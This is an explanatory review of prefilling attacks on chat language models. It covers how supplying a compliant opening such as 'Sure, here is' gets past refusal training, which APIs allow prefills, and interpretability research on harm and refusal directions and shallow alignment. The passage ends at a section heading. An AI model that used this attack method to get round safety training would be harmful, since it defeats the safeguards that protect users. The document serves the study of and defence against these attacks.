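# What happens inside a language model when it continues a prefilled harmful response

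## What prefilling is and how a model carries information through a response

Prefilling means writing the opening of a language model's reply for it. The model then continues from that text as if it had written it. Developers mostly do this for mundane reasons, such as getting an answer in a fixed format. A prefilling attack uses the same technique to get around a chat model's training to refuse requests for help with serious harm. A model that would refuse such a request will often answer it once someone else has supplied the first words of a willing reply, even words as bland as "Sure, here is".

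By the time a safety-trained model has processed a harmful request, its internal numbers usually contain a sign that the request is harmful. Under a prefilling attack, the model complies anyway. The sign may fade as the reply goes on, it may persist but be outweighed by the text already in the reply, or something about the reply may replace it. Researchers can test these possibilities on models whose internals they can inspect, but understanding the tests requires some knowledge of how a model produces text and passes information from one word to the next.

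### Continuing a sequence

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. A program picks one of them, either the most probable or a random draw weighted by the probabilities, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again. If x stands for the request and y₁, y₂, y₃ for the tokens of the reply, the probability of a whole reply is a product:

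P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

The probability of each token after the first depends on the reply so far. This procedure does not record which of the earlier tokens the model chose and which came from elsewhere.

Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide to a widely used library for running language models, explains that models trained for chat continue a sequence of tokens, just as base models do. A base model is one that has had only its first training, on a huge body of text. A chat template turns a list of messages, each labeled system, user or assistant, into one sequence and inserts control tokens that show where each message begins and ends. These tokens vary from model to model, even between two chat models built on the same base model.

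The software normally ends the sequence with an assistant header, the template tokens that mark the start of the assistant's turn. Without it, a model may continue the user's message instead of replying. A few templates have no such header, but when there is one, the model predicts the first word of its reply at the header's last token.

### Writing the model's first words

To prefill a reply, someone writes its first few tokens after the header, leaves off the marker that would end the message, and has the model continue from there. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, write this as sampling from π(· | x, y≤k), where π is the model, x is the request, and y≤k is the k prefilled tokens. Without a prefill, the model would sample its first token from π(· | x). Depth is the number of response tokens already present when the model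 produces the next one, so a prefill of k tokens starts the model at depth k.

Prefilling fixes the first k tokens in the product above, so the model no longer chooses them. Suppose a model would open with a refusal 99 times in 100. Its safety in normal use then depends heavily on that first choice, and the probabilities of the tokens that follow a compliant opening rarely affect the output. A prefill supplies the compliant opening every time. How much this matters depends on how safety training has changed the later factors in the product. Qi and colleagues found that it changes them little, which they call shallow alignment.

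Prefilling takes one setting in Hugging Face's library, which strips the end-of-message tokens from the last message so that generation continues from it. The library returns an error if a user also requests a new assistant header. One of its standard tools treats any conversation that ends in an assistant message as a prefill. Models that write out their reasoning before answering often have a separate field for it, and a prefill can go there instead.

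Most uses of prefilling are harmless. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, once recommended it in *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* for skipping preambles, enforcing data formats such as JSON, and keeping the model in character during role-play. If a reply already starts with an opening brace and the name of the first field, the model is very likely to continue in JSON. In *Prefix Use Cases*, the developer Mistral AI also suggests prefilling to keep a model to one language, save tokens, and resist jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's safety training). Huawei Cloud suggests it for code completion and automatic email replies. Researchers also use it when running benchmarks. The testing program described in lm-evaluation-harness' *chat templates* can place a phrase after the assistant marker so that every model begins its answer the same way.

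Anthropic's current guidance also lists steering around unnecessary refusals as one of the ways developers used prefills. The mechanism is the same as in a prefilling attack, and the two differ only in whether the model should have refused the request.

Anyone who runs an open-weight model, one whose parameters the developer has published, can prefill it because they control how it generates text. Several commercial services also offer prefilling. DeepSeek's *Chat Completions API* describes a trial feature that forces a reply to begin with text the user supplies, and that also accepts supplied reasoning. Mistral AI offers an equivalent, as does Huawei Cloud for open-weight models it hosts. Alibaba Cloud's *Specify prefix continuation (Partial mode)* describes a version for Alibaba's Qwen models.

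According to Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, Claude models from the 4.6 generation and Claude Mythos Preview onwards no longer support a prefill on the last assistant turn, and a request that contains one returns an error. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* confirms that this applies to its newest models too. Anthropic says that models now follow instructions well enough to make most prefills unnecessary. Earlier models still accept them, including Claude Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic counts among its current models. With the newer models, developers can no longer write the start of the next reply, but they can still insert assistant messages elsewhere in the conversation and so edit the supposed record of past replies.

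### Hidden states and attention

Between the incoming tokens and the outgoing probabilities lies a stack of layers. At each layer the model holds one vector per token, a list of numbers usually between one and several thousand long. This is the hidden state for that token at that layer. It starts as a fixed code for the token itself and changes as it moves up the stack. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, set out the arithmetic, which in slightly simpler notation, with h(i, l) for the state of token i entering layer l, runs:

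m(i, l) = h(i, l) + Attention(h(1, l), …, h(i, l))

h(i, l+1) = m(i, l) + MLP(m(i, l))

Attention moves information between tokens. For token i, it computes a weight for each available position and adds up information from those positions in proportion to the weights, which sum to one. The MLP, a small neural network inside each layer, then processes token i alone. Both steps add their outputs to the token's existing vector, so information can persist through many layers. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into probabilities for the next token.

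The most important detail for prefilling is the range inside the brackets, 1 to i, which means that attention at token i draws only on that token and the ones before it. For the last word of a request, the state entering the first layer depends only on the word itself. The state entering the second layer depends on the first-layer states of that word and the words before it. The same reasoning applies at every later layer, so text that comes after the word cannot affect its state at any layer. The hidden states over the request are therefore bit-for-bit identical with and without a prefill, as Kwon observes in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026).

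The architecture guarantees that a prefilling attack leaves the model's sign of harm over the request intact, so a researcher who finds it intact has learned nothing about the attack, as Kwon points out. Researchers need to measure how strong the sign was to begin with and how the model uses it at later tokens. Jailbreaks that reword the request or add text to it differ because they can change the states over the request itself.

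The guarantee also covers the assistant header, which comes before the prefill. At the header's last token, the model computes the same state as it would without the prefill, and therefore the same next-token probabilities. For a harmful request, nearly all of that probability may be on tokens that begin a refusal. These probabilities go unused because the prefill already supplies the next token. The model generates its first token from the state at the end of the prefill.

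Information about the request can reach that state, and every later one, through attention directly to the request, whose states remain available however long the reply grows. It can also come from header or response tokens whose states have already absorbed it, or from the text of the reply, since an answer reveals a good deal about the question. When a signal "fades", later tokens are picking up less of it, or none, even though it is still in the model. One plausible reason is that attention weights sum to one, so each new response token competes with the request for a share. Fading is not inevitable, though, because training can teach a model to keep a large share on a few tokens far back.

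### Finding a signal in a vector

The numbers in a hidden state are not labeled, so researchers learn how a property is represented by comparing examples. They can do this with a linear probe, a simple classifier that multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and turns the total into a score between 0 and 1. Kwon's harm probe is a linear probe trained on hidden states at the last token of the prompt. Some of the prompts are harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard test set, and others are harmless instructions from the Alpaca dataset. The probe then scores requests that were not in its training data.

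A more direct approach is to compare averages. Arditi and colleagues ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through each model and subtracted the mean hidden state of the harmless set from that of the harmful set. The resulting difference-of-means vector points from harmless towards harmful, and a new hidden state's position along it serves as a score.

An example with two numbers per state shows how the score works. Suppose the harmful mean is (4, 5) and the harmless mean is (1, 1). Their difference is (3, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives a direction of (0.6, 0.8). The projection of a new state (5, 2) onto this direction is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 2 = 4.6. The harmful mean projects to 6.4 and the harmless mean to 1.4, so the new state is slightly on the harmful side of the midpoint, 3.9. The state (9, −1) is very different from (5, 2) but also projects to 4.6, because none of the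 difference lies along this direction. One vector can hold many properties at once because it can vary in other directions without changing this score.

The usual measure of a probe or direction is its AUC, the chance that it scores a random positive example above a random negative one. If three harmful requests project to 6, 5 and 3, and three harmless ones to 4, 2 and 1, the harmful request scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so adding ten to all six would not change it. This makes it useful when the general level of hidden states shifts between the request and the reply. Comparing raw projections at different tokens requires caution, because they may rise or fall for reasons unrelated to harm.

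A classifier trained on AdvBench and Alpaca might have learned only to detect violent vocabulary, so Kwon also tests it on harmless questions that sound alarming, such as how to kill a Python process (a running computer program). In this literature, a harm direction separates harmful requests from harmless ones, and a refusal direction separates refusing from complying. Arditi and colleagues call their vector a refusal direction, although they compute it from harmful and harmless requests. The name fits because they then test candidates from every layer and every template token after the instruction, and keep the one that best switches refusal on and off. The two directions are hard to distinguish in a model that refuses nearly everything harmful and nothing else. Under a prefilling attack they must differ, because the request is harmful but the model complies.

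### Reading a signal and showing that it matters

A high AUC means that the information is present in a form a simple classifier can use, but it doesn't show whether the model uses it. Hidden states carry plenty of information that doesn't affect the next token, so a signal of harm could in principle be present but unused while something else causes refusal. To show that a signal causes behaviour, a researcher has to change it and see whether the output changes.

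Arditi and colleagues add the refusal direction to the model's hidden states while it handles harmless instructions, to see whether it starts refusing them. They also erase the direction while the model handles harmful instructions, to see whether it stops refusing those. Erasing the direction means subtracting a state's projection onto it. In the toy case, subtracting 4.6 × (0.6, 0.8) from (5, 2) leaves (2.24, −1.68), whose projection onto the direction is zero. If adding the direction causes refusals and erasing it stops them, the direction helps cause refusal. Adding a vector is one form of patching, the general term for replacing or adding to hidden states at chosen tokens and layers. Another form copies in a whole state from a different run of the model, such as one in which it refused.

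Attention knockout changes the connections between tokens without editing the vectors themselves. The researcher stops chosen tokens from drawing on certain others, for example by blocking the early words of the reply from drawing on the prefill. Kwon's version adds ln(1 − λ) to the raw attention score of each such connection before the model converts scores into weights. Setting λ to 1 removes the connection, while setting it to 0.5 halves the connection's weight relative to the rest.

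Such experiments need controls, since almost any disruption to a model's internal states will change what it writes. Kwon compares each added direction with random vectors of the same length, and each knockout with one that removes an equal amount of attention from other tokens. Matching the amount of attention matters because a few tokens in any sequence receive far more attention than the prefill does, so cutting attention to an arbitrary stretch with the same number of tokens would not be a fair comparison. When Kwon copied in whole hidden states from harmful requests, refusal returned every time, but control states from harmless requests worked just as well, so the effect came from the disruption rather than from information about harm.

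### Three hypotheses

With these tools, we can state what might happen to the harm signal as predictions. We can split the signal into a request-harm signal, which is information in the hidden states that the user's request is harmful, and a response-harm signal, which is information that the reply so far is harmful. Only the request-harm signal can exist over the request tokens. From the first response token onwards, either or both may be present.

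If the request-harm signal fades, probes for it on response tokens should do worse deeper into the response, with AUC falling towards 0.5. The model would comply because it has little information left about the request's harmfulness when it picks its next token.

If the signal persists but the text already in the response overrides it, probes should still detect the signal well into the harmful answer. This hypothesis also needs causal evidence, because a signal could stay detectable without ever affecting the output, and then there would be nothing to override. If the hypothesis is right, strengthening the signal at the response tokens or weakening the prefill's influence should restore at least some refusals.

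If the signal is replaced, probes will still find harm in mid-response, but the harm they find will belong to the reply. This is easy to confuse with persistence, because in an ordinary prefilling attack a harmful request and a harmful reply arrive together, and a probe could score well by detecting either one. Mismatched pairs separate them. A researcher can attach harmless reply text to a harmful request, or harmful reply text to a harmless request, and look at the score at a late response token:

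| Hypothesis | Harmful request, harmless reply text | Harmless request, harmful reply text |
|---|---|---|
| The request signal fades, and nothing takes its place | Low | Low |
| The request signal persists | High | Low |
| A response signal replaces it | Low | High |

High scores in both columns would mean that the two signals coexist. Kwon found that such pairs were needed when measuring the projection onto the harm direction at the start of the reply. The projection fell under the attack, but it fell further when the prefilled opening was a harmless remark, so Kwon interprets it as reflecting whichever token is at that position.

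A probe trained to detect harm at the last token of a request may fail at the fiftieth token of a reply even if the information hasn't faded, because the model stores it along a different direction there. Training a new probe at each token position in the reply is a safer test. But if the training examples pair harmful requests only with harmful replies, we can't tell whether the new probe detects harm in the request or in the reply, so the examples must also include mismatched pairs, such as harmful requests with harmless replies.

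## Why refusal is decided in the first few output tokens

A prefill fixes the opening words of the response, so whether the model still refuses depends on how safety training changed its predictions after those words. Qi and colleagues measured this change in Meta's Llama-2-7B and Google's Gemma-7B, open-weight models that each have a base version and an aligned chat version. Most of their tests use HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories, with GPT-4 judging whether each response is harmful.

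### What a few words of refusal can do

These models nearly always begin a refusal with the same few words. Llama-2-7B-Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1% of the HEx-PHI instructions, and the aligned Gemma began with "I am unable" on 96.7%. Qi and colleagues tested how much these words matter by prefilling them in the base models' responses. The table shows the share of responses that were harmful.

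| Opening supplied to the base model | Llama-2-7B | Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I cannot" | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I cannot fulfill" | 5.4% | 2.7% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

The aligned versions scored 0% and 2.1% with no opening supplied, so five words of refusal bring a base model's score roughly level with a safety-trained model's. Qi and colleagues attribute this to ordinary text, from which a base model learns that people who begin by declining a request rarely go on to fulfil it. Safety training could exploit this pattern by making the refusal opening likely without changing what comes after it.

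### Comparing the models token by token

To find out whether real training takes this shortcut, Qi and colleagues compared the aligned and base models' predictions at each position using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two probability distributions P and Q over the next token v, it is

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(v) × ln(P(v) / Q(v))

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. It is zero when the distributions are identical and grows as P favours tokens that Q considers unlikely. As an illustration, suppose there are only two kinds of next token, those that begin a refusal and those that don't. If the aligned model gives them 0.98 and 0.02 and the base model 0.10 and 0.90, the divergence is about 2.16. If the aligned model gives 0.55 and 0.45 further into the reply, and the base model 0.50 and 0.50, it is about 0.005.

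The comparison needs both models to read the same text, so Qi and colleagues had a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5-Turbo write harmful answers to the 330 instructions. They then ran the aligned and base models over each answer and measured how much their predictions diverged at each token. For both Llama and Gemma, the divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than at later ones. This means once a harmful answer is under way, the aligned model predicts the next token much as the base model would.

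Newer models show a similar profile, though the later values are not always close to zero. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports a divergence of about 1.8 at the early positions and about 0.5 at the late ones for Llama 3.1 8B. Some of the difference may have little to do with safety. Bach and colleagues found that the tokens the base model favours more than the aligned model does are mostly punctuation, formatting and common words. KL divergence measures how far apart two distributions are but, as Qi and colleagues point out, not whether the difference makes a model safer.

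*Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared the predictions of Qwen3-0.6B, a small reasoning model, with those of an identical copy that also read an instruction to behave safely. Across 500 harmful examples, the predictions differed most near the start of the response, where a reply turns towards refusal or compliance. The difference was largest within the first 10 tokens and decayed after token 30.

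### Refusal after harmful openings of growing length

If the later predictions are close to the base model's, a harmful opening should be enough to produce a harmful answer. Qi and colleagues tested this by prefilling the first few tokens of harmful answers they had already collected. Llama-2-7B-Chat produced no harmful responses without a prefill, but produced them 42.1% of the time after 5 tokens, 51.5% after 10, 56.1% after 20 and 57.0% after 40. The remaining responses were presumably mostly refusals.

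The first five prefilled tokens caused most of the increase in harmful answers, and the next 35 added only 15 percentage points, as shallow alignment predicts. But Llama-2-7B-Chat still avoided a harmful answer in more than two out of five cases after 40 harmful tokens. That is harder to reconcile with the strongest version of the idea, in which safety training has no effect beyond the opening. Part of this remaining avoidance may come from the base model, which was itself not harmful in 31% of cases when it answered freely.

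These models are now old, but the weakness is still widespread. In *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) found it in all 50 open-weight models they tested, which came from six providers.

An experiment without prefills also supports the importance of the opening. Further training on a few harmful examples can remove a model's tendency to refuse. When Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 such examples, its harmful-response rate rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six updates, and its predictions changed most at the first few tokens. They then repeated the training with a penalty that discouraged changes strongly at the first five tokens and weakly after that. The final harmful-response rate was 4.6%, compared with 88.9% under ordinary training. For Gemma, the figures were 1.9% and 81.6%. Limiting changes to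 the opening predictions was enough to preserve most refusals, at least when the model wrote its own opening.

### Situations that training leaves out

Training changes little beyond the opening partly because the probability of a whole harmful answer is a product with one factor per token. Training can bring that product to zero by setting the first factor to zero, even if all the others stay at 1. Qi and colleagues use this extreme case to show that a model can be very unlikely to produce a whole harmful answer, yet still likely to continue it once the first token is supplied.

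Training does not correct this. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to reproduce example responses, and example refusals do not normally begin with half a harmful answer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model writes its own responses and a second model, trained on human preferences, scores them. Once the model has learned to open with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening, so it is almost never penalized for continuing one. Qi and colleagues propose to fill this gap by adding training examples that start harmfully and turn into refusals.

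This explanation covers which situations appear in training, but not why training on a complete refusal, which may run to hundreds of tokens, would mainly affect the first few.

### Why well-predicted tokens teach little

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* that the base model can already predict the later tokens of a refusal, so training on those tokens changes the model little. Models learn by gradient descent, which adjusts each weight in proportion to how much a small change in it would reduce the training loss. In supervised fine-tuning, the loss at each position is the negative log of the probability the model gives the correct next token.

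Before a model produces probabilities, it gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, or logit, written z. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. For the correct token y,

ln p(y) = z(y) − ln Σ exp(z(v))

and the derivative of this with respect to z(y) is 1 − p(y). The push that training gives to the correct token's logit is therefore proportional to how far its probability falls short of 1.

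Suppose the base model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 0.02. The gradient on its logit is 0.98. Later in the same refusal, the model might give the correct next token a probability of 0.95, where the gradient is only 0.05. Adding each gradient to its logit, with the other logits held fixed, would raise the first probability from 0.02 to about 0.05 and the second from 0.950 to 0.952.

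Lyu and colleagues turn this observation into a theorem. They define a base model as having autoregressive consistency on a dataset if, for every response in it and every ε > 0, there is a position t_c after which the model always gives the actual next token a probability above 1 − ε. Any finite response satisfies this definition trivially, since t_c could be its last token. The condition matters only if t_c comes early, so that a short opening makes the rest of the response nearly certain. Lyu and colleagues assume this holds for both the refusals and the harmful answers used in safety training.

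The next step is a bound on the softmax Jacobian. This is a matrix A that records how much each token's probability changes when each logit changes. If p is the vector of probabilities, then A = diag(p) − ppᵀ, so its diagonal entries are p(v)(1 − p(v)) and its other entries are −p(v)p(w). All its eigenvalues lie between 0 and 1, which means that the sum of its squared entries cannot exceed the sum of its diagonal entries. It follows that

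‖A‖² ≤ 1 − Σ p(v)² ≤ 1 − p(y)² < 2ε

When one token takes nearly all the probability, every entry of the matrix is small, so nudging the logits barely changes the prediction. To extend this to the weights, Lyu and colleagues assume that the logits change with the weights at a rate of at most some constant C. The prediction's gradient with respect to the weights is then below C√(2ε). The gradient of the log-probability, which the loss uses, is below C√(2ε)/(1 − ε) for each late token. In a response of T tokens, the late tokens together contribute at most (T − t_c) times this amount.

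The first update barely alters the late predictions, so they remain nearly certain, and the next update barely alters them either. Lyu and colleagues extend this by induction to any fixed number of updates, as long as the learning rate is small enough and the gradients and second derivatives stay bounded. They conclude that the aligned model ends up close to the base model at every position after t_c.

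The theorem covers supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of responses and raises the probability of the preferred one relative to the other. DPO's data include harmful answers, so training also reaches positions in the middle of them. But a single number scales the gradient at every position in a pair, and it shrinks as the model comes to favour the refusal overall. A large change to the first tokens alone can shrink this number and so weaken the training signal at all other positions.

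### How much survives at realistic probabilities

Lyu and colleagues checked their assumption of autoregressive consistency on Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, using 256 harmful instructions, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer. The average probability of the actual next token rose sharply after the first few positions, then levelled off nearer to 0.5 than to 1. They acknowledge that this supports only a "soft" version of the assumption and does not verify it. They add that 0.5 is already high for open-ended writing, where several wordings would do equally well.

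The argument is much weaker if a late token's probability is 0.5. The gradient on the correct token's logit is then 0.5, about half the value for the first refusal word, whereas at a probability of 0.95 it is about a twentieth. Increasing the logit by 0.5 would raise the token's probability from 0.50 to 0.62, a larger change than the first word's rise from 0.02 to 0.05. The upper limit on each late token's contribution also rises, from 0.33C at a probability of 0.95 to 2C at 0.5.

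The theorem's learning-rate condition also tightens. It limits the total distance the weights can travel during training before the guarantee lapses. This limit is proportional to √(ε + δ) − √ε, where δ is the change in late predictions we are willing to tolerate. With δ at 0.01, the expression equals 0.021 for late tokens with probability 0.95, 0.007 for late tokens with probability 0.5, and 0.005 for a token with probability 0.02. At the measured probabilities, the guarantee for late predictions is therefore only slightly stronger than it would be for the first word. The predictions may still hold beyond the limit, but this proof no longer guarantees it.

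There are also many more late tokens than early ones. Qi and colleagues quote a refusal that is 325 tokens long. If its first 5 tokens each have a gradient of size 0.98 and the other 320 each have one of size 0.5, the totals are 4.9 and 160. Even if the late gradients were only 0.05 each, they would total 16. These totals exaggerate the late tokens' influence, because gradients that point in different directions cancel. Refusals tend to open with the same words and then diverge, so the early gradients may reinforce one another while the later ones partly cancel. That would support the conclusion, but Lyu and colleagues' proof does not depend on this effect, and they do not measure it.

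Averages can mislead here too, because a mean of 0.5 might come from a mixture of tokens near 1, such as the second half of a common phrase, and tokens near 0, such as the first word of a new sentence. Some late positions would then have almost no gradient, while others would have nearly as much as the opening.

Fu and colleagues describe supervised fine-tuning in nearly the opposite way. They argue that because its loss weights every position equally, it spreads its gradients across the whole response and dilutes the part that matters. After they fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B on its own safe responses, it still differed from the safety-instructed copy throughout the response, including in the early window. Equal weights in the loss need not produce equal gradients, so this does not contradict the calculation above. But with late tokens at 0.5, much of the gradient probably does go to them. Qi and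 colleagues come closest to settling the matter, since they measured gradient sizes at each position and found the largest at the start. However, they were training an aligned model on harmful answers, which is the reverse of safety training.

### Late changes that don't affect harm

Lyu and colleagues' point about equivalent wordings doesn't fix the proof, because the softmax Jacobian treats each token separately. If two synonyms each have a probability of 0.5 and the training example uses one of them, the gradient will raise that one's probability without making the model more likely to refuse. The changes relevant to shallow alignment are those that affect whether the response is harmful.

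Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, bases an account of RLHF on this distinction, and the account does not assume that late tokens are nearly certain. Young treats training as minimising both the expected harm of the model's responses and their KL divergence from the base model. The KL term discourages unnecessary changes. Let H(t) be the expected harm of the finished response, given its first t tokens. Young proves that position t contributes to the harm gradient only through the covariance between H(t) and the gradient of the log-probability of the token chosen there. If every possible token at that position leads to the same expected harm, the covariance is zero.

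If a response has reached "I apologize, but I cannot" and every likely continuation is harmless, the expected harm is zero whichever word comes next. The harm gradient at that position is therefore zero, even if "help" and "assist" are about equally probable. Young calls the point at which harm is settled the harm horizon. Changing the model's predictions beyond that point would not reduce harm, and the penalty for departing from the base model discourages such changes.

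Qi and colleagues' experiment with refusal openings gives a rough idea of how early the horizon comes. After "I cannot", between 9% and 16% of the base models' responses still turned out harmful, so a later word could still make some difference. After "I apologize, but I cannot", only 1% to 2% did. Young also derives a gradual version of the result, in which the gradient at a position gets smaller as the position controls less variation in harm. This version fits the numbers better than a sharp cutoff.

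The late divergence that remains in Llama 3.1 8B is also consistent with this explanation. A model uses the same weights at every position, so changes that target the first few tokens will also alter later predictions. Young shows that these side effects can keep the late KL divergence above zero without being correlated with harm. This predicts that an aligned model deep in a harmful answer may assign different next-token probabilities than the base model but should be no more likely to turn back to refusal. Testing this would require giving both models the same harmful text and measuring how often each one recovers, because KL divergence alone doesn't measure recovery.

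The best-supported explanations seem to be the gap in the training data and the fact that harm is settled early, since neither requires late tokens to be nearly certain. Lyu and colleagues' theorem describes an idealised limit of a real effect, but at measured probabilities that effect is probably too weak to explain the whole pattern.

Their idea of consistency is more persuasive as a description of how models continue text. When Lyu and colleagues interrupted a refusal with a short piece of a harmful answer, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-2-9b-it continued without returning to refusal more than 75% of the time. They counted a response as a failure if its next 50 tokens contained none of a list of stock refusal phrases, so the failures could include some text that was incoherent rather than harmful. Even so, opening with a refusal clearly doesn't bind the model to keep refusing. The first tokens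 usually determine whether a model refuses because that is where it commits to one course, but the point of commitment can move. In *ShallowDefend*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models to assess a request and state a decision before replying, and found that the training had its main effect in that short preamble.

### Similar outputs, unknown insides

All of these measurements and proofs concern output probabilities. A small KL divergence at the fiftieth token means that the aligned and base models make similar predictions there. It doesn't show whether the harm signal in their hidden states has faded, persisted or been replaced. Both models might represent the harm and continue anyway, or neither might represent it. Young also notes that the analysis covers output distributions and doesn't explain how internal representations produce them.

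There is some evidence that safety training affects more of a model's internals than its outputs suggest. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, looked for individual weights that help a model write harmful answers but matter little for ordinary tasks. They scored each weight by multiplying its value by the gradient of the loss on harmful answers, excluded weights important for benign text, and set the highest-scoring of the rest to zero. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and two Qwen2.5 models, removing 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights sharply reduced harmful answers under several attacks. The altered models returned to refusing even after a harmful prefill. Removing the next-highest-scoring weights, or random weights of similar size, did not have this effect.

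The ability to produce harmful answers was much more clearly separated from other abilities in aligned models than in their base versions. In OLMo-3-7B, which has public checkpoints from successive stages of training, this separation emerged gradually, especially once preference training began. Orgad and colleagues infer that alignment training reorganises the mechanisms that produce harmful text, though a prefill can still activate them. They caution that the effects of alignment are hard to distinguish from those of additional training in general. Mistral-7B-Instruct, which had instruction training but no explicit safety training, showed no such separation once they had also disabled refusal.

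The altered models could still recognise harmful requests and explain why they were dangerous, so writing harmful text and recognising harm must depend on at least partly different weights. A model could therefore do both at once. These experiments don't show whether a model still registers the harm in the middle of a prefilled answer, because they changed weights and examined the resulting text but did not read the model's hidden states.

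## What the model registers about the request before it answers

After Orgad and colleagues removed the weights for writing harmful text, their models could still recognise a harmful request. A model under a prefilling attack may also recognise the harm but write the answer anyway. To test this, we first need to know what its hidden states contain by the end of the request, before the prefill begins.

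### A direction for refusal

Early work looked for representations of refusal rather than harm. Arditi and colleagues found a refusal direction in each of 13 chat models from five families, ranging from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Erasing it largely disabled refusal on 100 harmful instructions, and adding it made the models refuse harmless ones. With the direction added, Gemma 7B declined to list three health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

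The direction might represent harm, which then leads the model to refuse, or it might only push the model towards refusing, with a reason generated afterwards. Arditi and colleagues' method can't distinguish between these possibilities because their models refused nearly all harmful requests and almost no others.

A side result from Arditi and colleagues suggests that recognising harm and refusing are separate. They edited the weights to erase the refusal direction permanently, then tested the altered models on 159 harmful requests. Without a system prompt, the altered Llama-2 7B complied with 79.9% of them. With its default system prompt, which tells it to avoid harmful content, it complied with 22.6%. For the 70B version, the figures were 62.9% and 4.4%. Arditi and colleagues suspect that the altered models had lost their own refusal mechanism but could still follow instructions. A model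 can only follow an instruction to avoid harmful content if it can tell which content is harmful, so the altered models seem to have kept that ability.

### Harm and refusal at neighbouring tokens

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, looked for information about harmfulness and refusal at different tokens. They had noticed that chat models refuse far fewer harmful instructions when the template tokens after the instruction are missing. The last token of the instruction and the last template token can both draw on the whole instruction, so they examined what changes between the two.

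They compared hidden states at these two tokens in chat versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2. To separate harm from refusal, they collected harmful instructions that a model answered and harmless ones that it refused, none of which used a jailbreak. At each layer, they found the centre of the hidden states for refused harmful instructions and the centre for answered harmless ones, then measured which centre each collected instruction was closer to.

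At the last token of the instruction, harmful instructions that the model answered were closer to the other harmful ones, and harmless instructions that it refused were closer to the other harmless ones. At the last template token, both kinds instead grouped by whether the model refused. Zhao and colleagues also checked the other template tokens and the tokens just before the end of the instruction, but both kinds grouped by harm in all three models only at the last instruction token.

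Zhao and colleagues raise another way to read the result at the template token. A model that answers a harmful instruction may have misclassified it as harmless by that token. Its states would still be grouped by how harmful the model judged the instruction to be, even though that judgment was wrong. The grouping alone can't rule this out.

### An experiment that pulls the two apart

Zhao and colleagues therefore used steering, which means adding a direction to the model's hidden states. Their harm direction is the difference between the average hidden states of harmful and harmless instructions at the last instruction token, and their refusal direction comes from the last template token. Adding either direction to the hidden states of a harmless instruction makes the model refuse, so the two directions' effects can't be told apart by whether the model refuses.

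Zhao and colleagues needed a task in which registering harm and refusing lead to different words. In their reply inversion task, the prompt describes a user's request and asks whether it could cause harm. The model must answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. The table lists the typical answers they report.

| Request | No steering | Steering with the harm direction | Adding the refusal direction |
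|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | "No" | "Certainly" (direction added) | "No" |
| Harmful | "Certainly" | "No" (direction subtracted) | "No" |

For harmless requests, adding the refusal direction leaves the answer at "No". This is weak evidence that the direction doesn't represent harm, since a vector with no effect would give the same result. The harmful requests are a better test. If the refusal direction represented harm, adding it should reinforce "Certainly", but it changes the answer to "No". The harm direction has the effect expected of a representation of harm in both rows.

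A commenter on the online summary of the work objected that "No" is an answer to the question, whereas a real refusal would be declining to answer. One of the researchers replied in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* that the "refusal direction" is named for its function, which is to make the model produce words that mean refusal in the given context. On this account, the direction is shallower than a decision to decline, which fits the evidence that safety training works largely through the opening words of a reply.

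Zhao and colleagues found that the harm direction varies more between categories of risk than the refusal direction does. When they fine-tuned models to accept harmful instructions, refusals disappeared but the harm signal changed little.

Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, found a similar result in 12 small models from four families. Four of the models were public versions of chat models with the refusal direction removed. A linear direction separated harmful from harmless requests about as well in these models as in the ordinary chat versions, with AUCs within 0.003 of each other.

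The angles between these directions are harder to interpret. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between Zhao and colleagues' two directions is only about 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Llorente-Saguer found an average angle of about 73 degrees between a direction from the last template token and one from the words of the request, but cautions that both could reflect the same feature. Kwon also measured a cosine of about 0.1 between a harm direction and a refusal direction, and at first concluded that refusal depends on a feature separate from harm. Kwon later withdrew this conclusion because the test set contained many harmless but alarming questions that the model refused, so the "refusal" direction partly reflected alarming wording. The reply inversion task is better evidence for the separation than any of these angles.

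### The harm signal under a prefill

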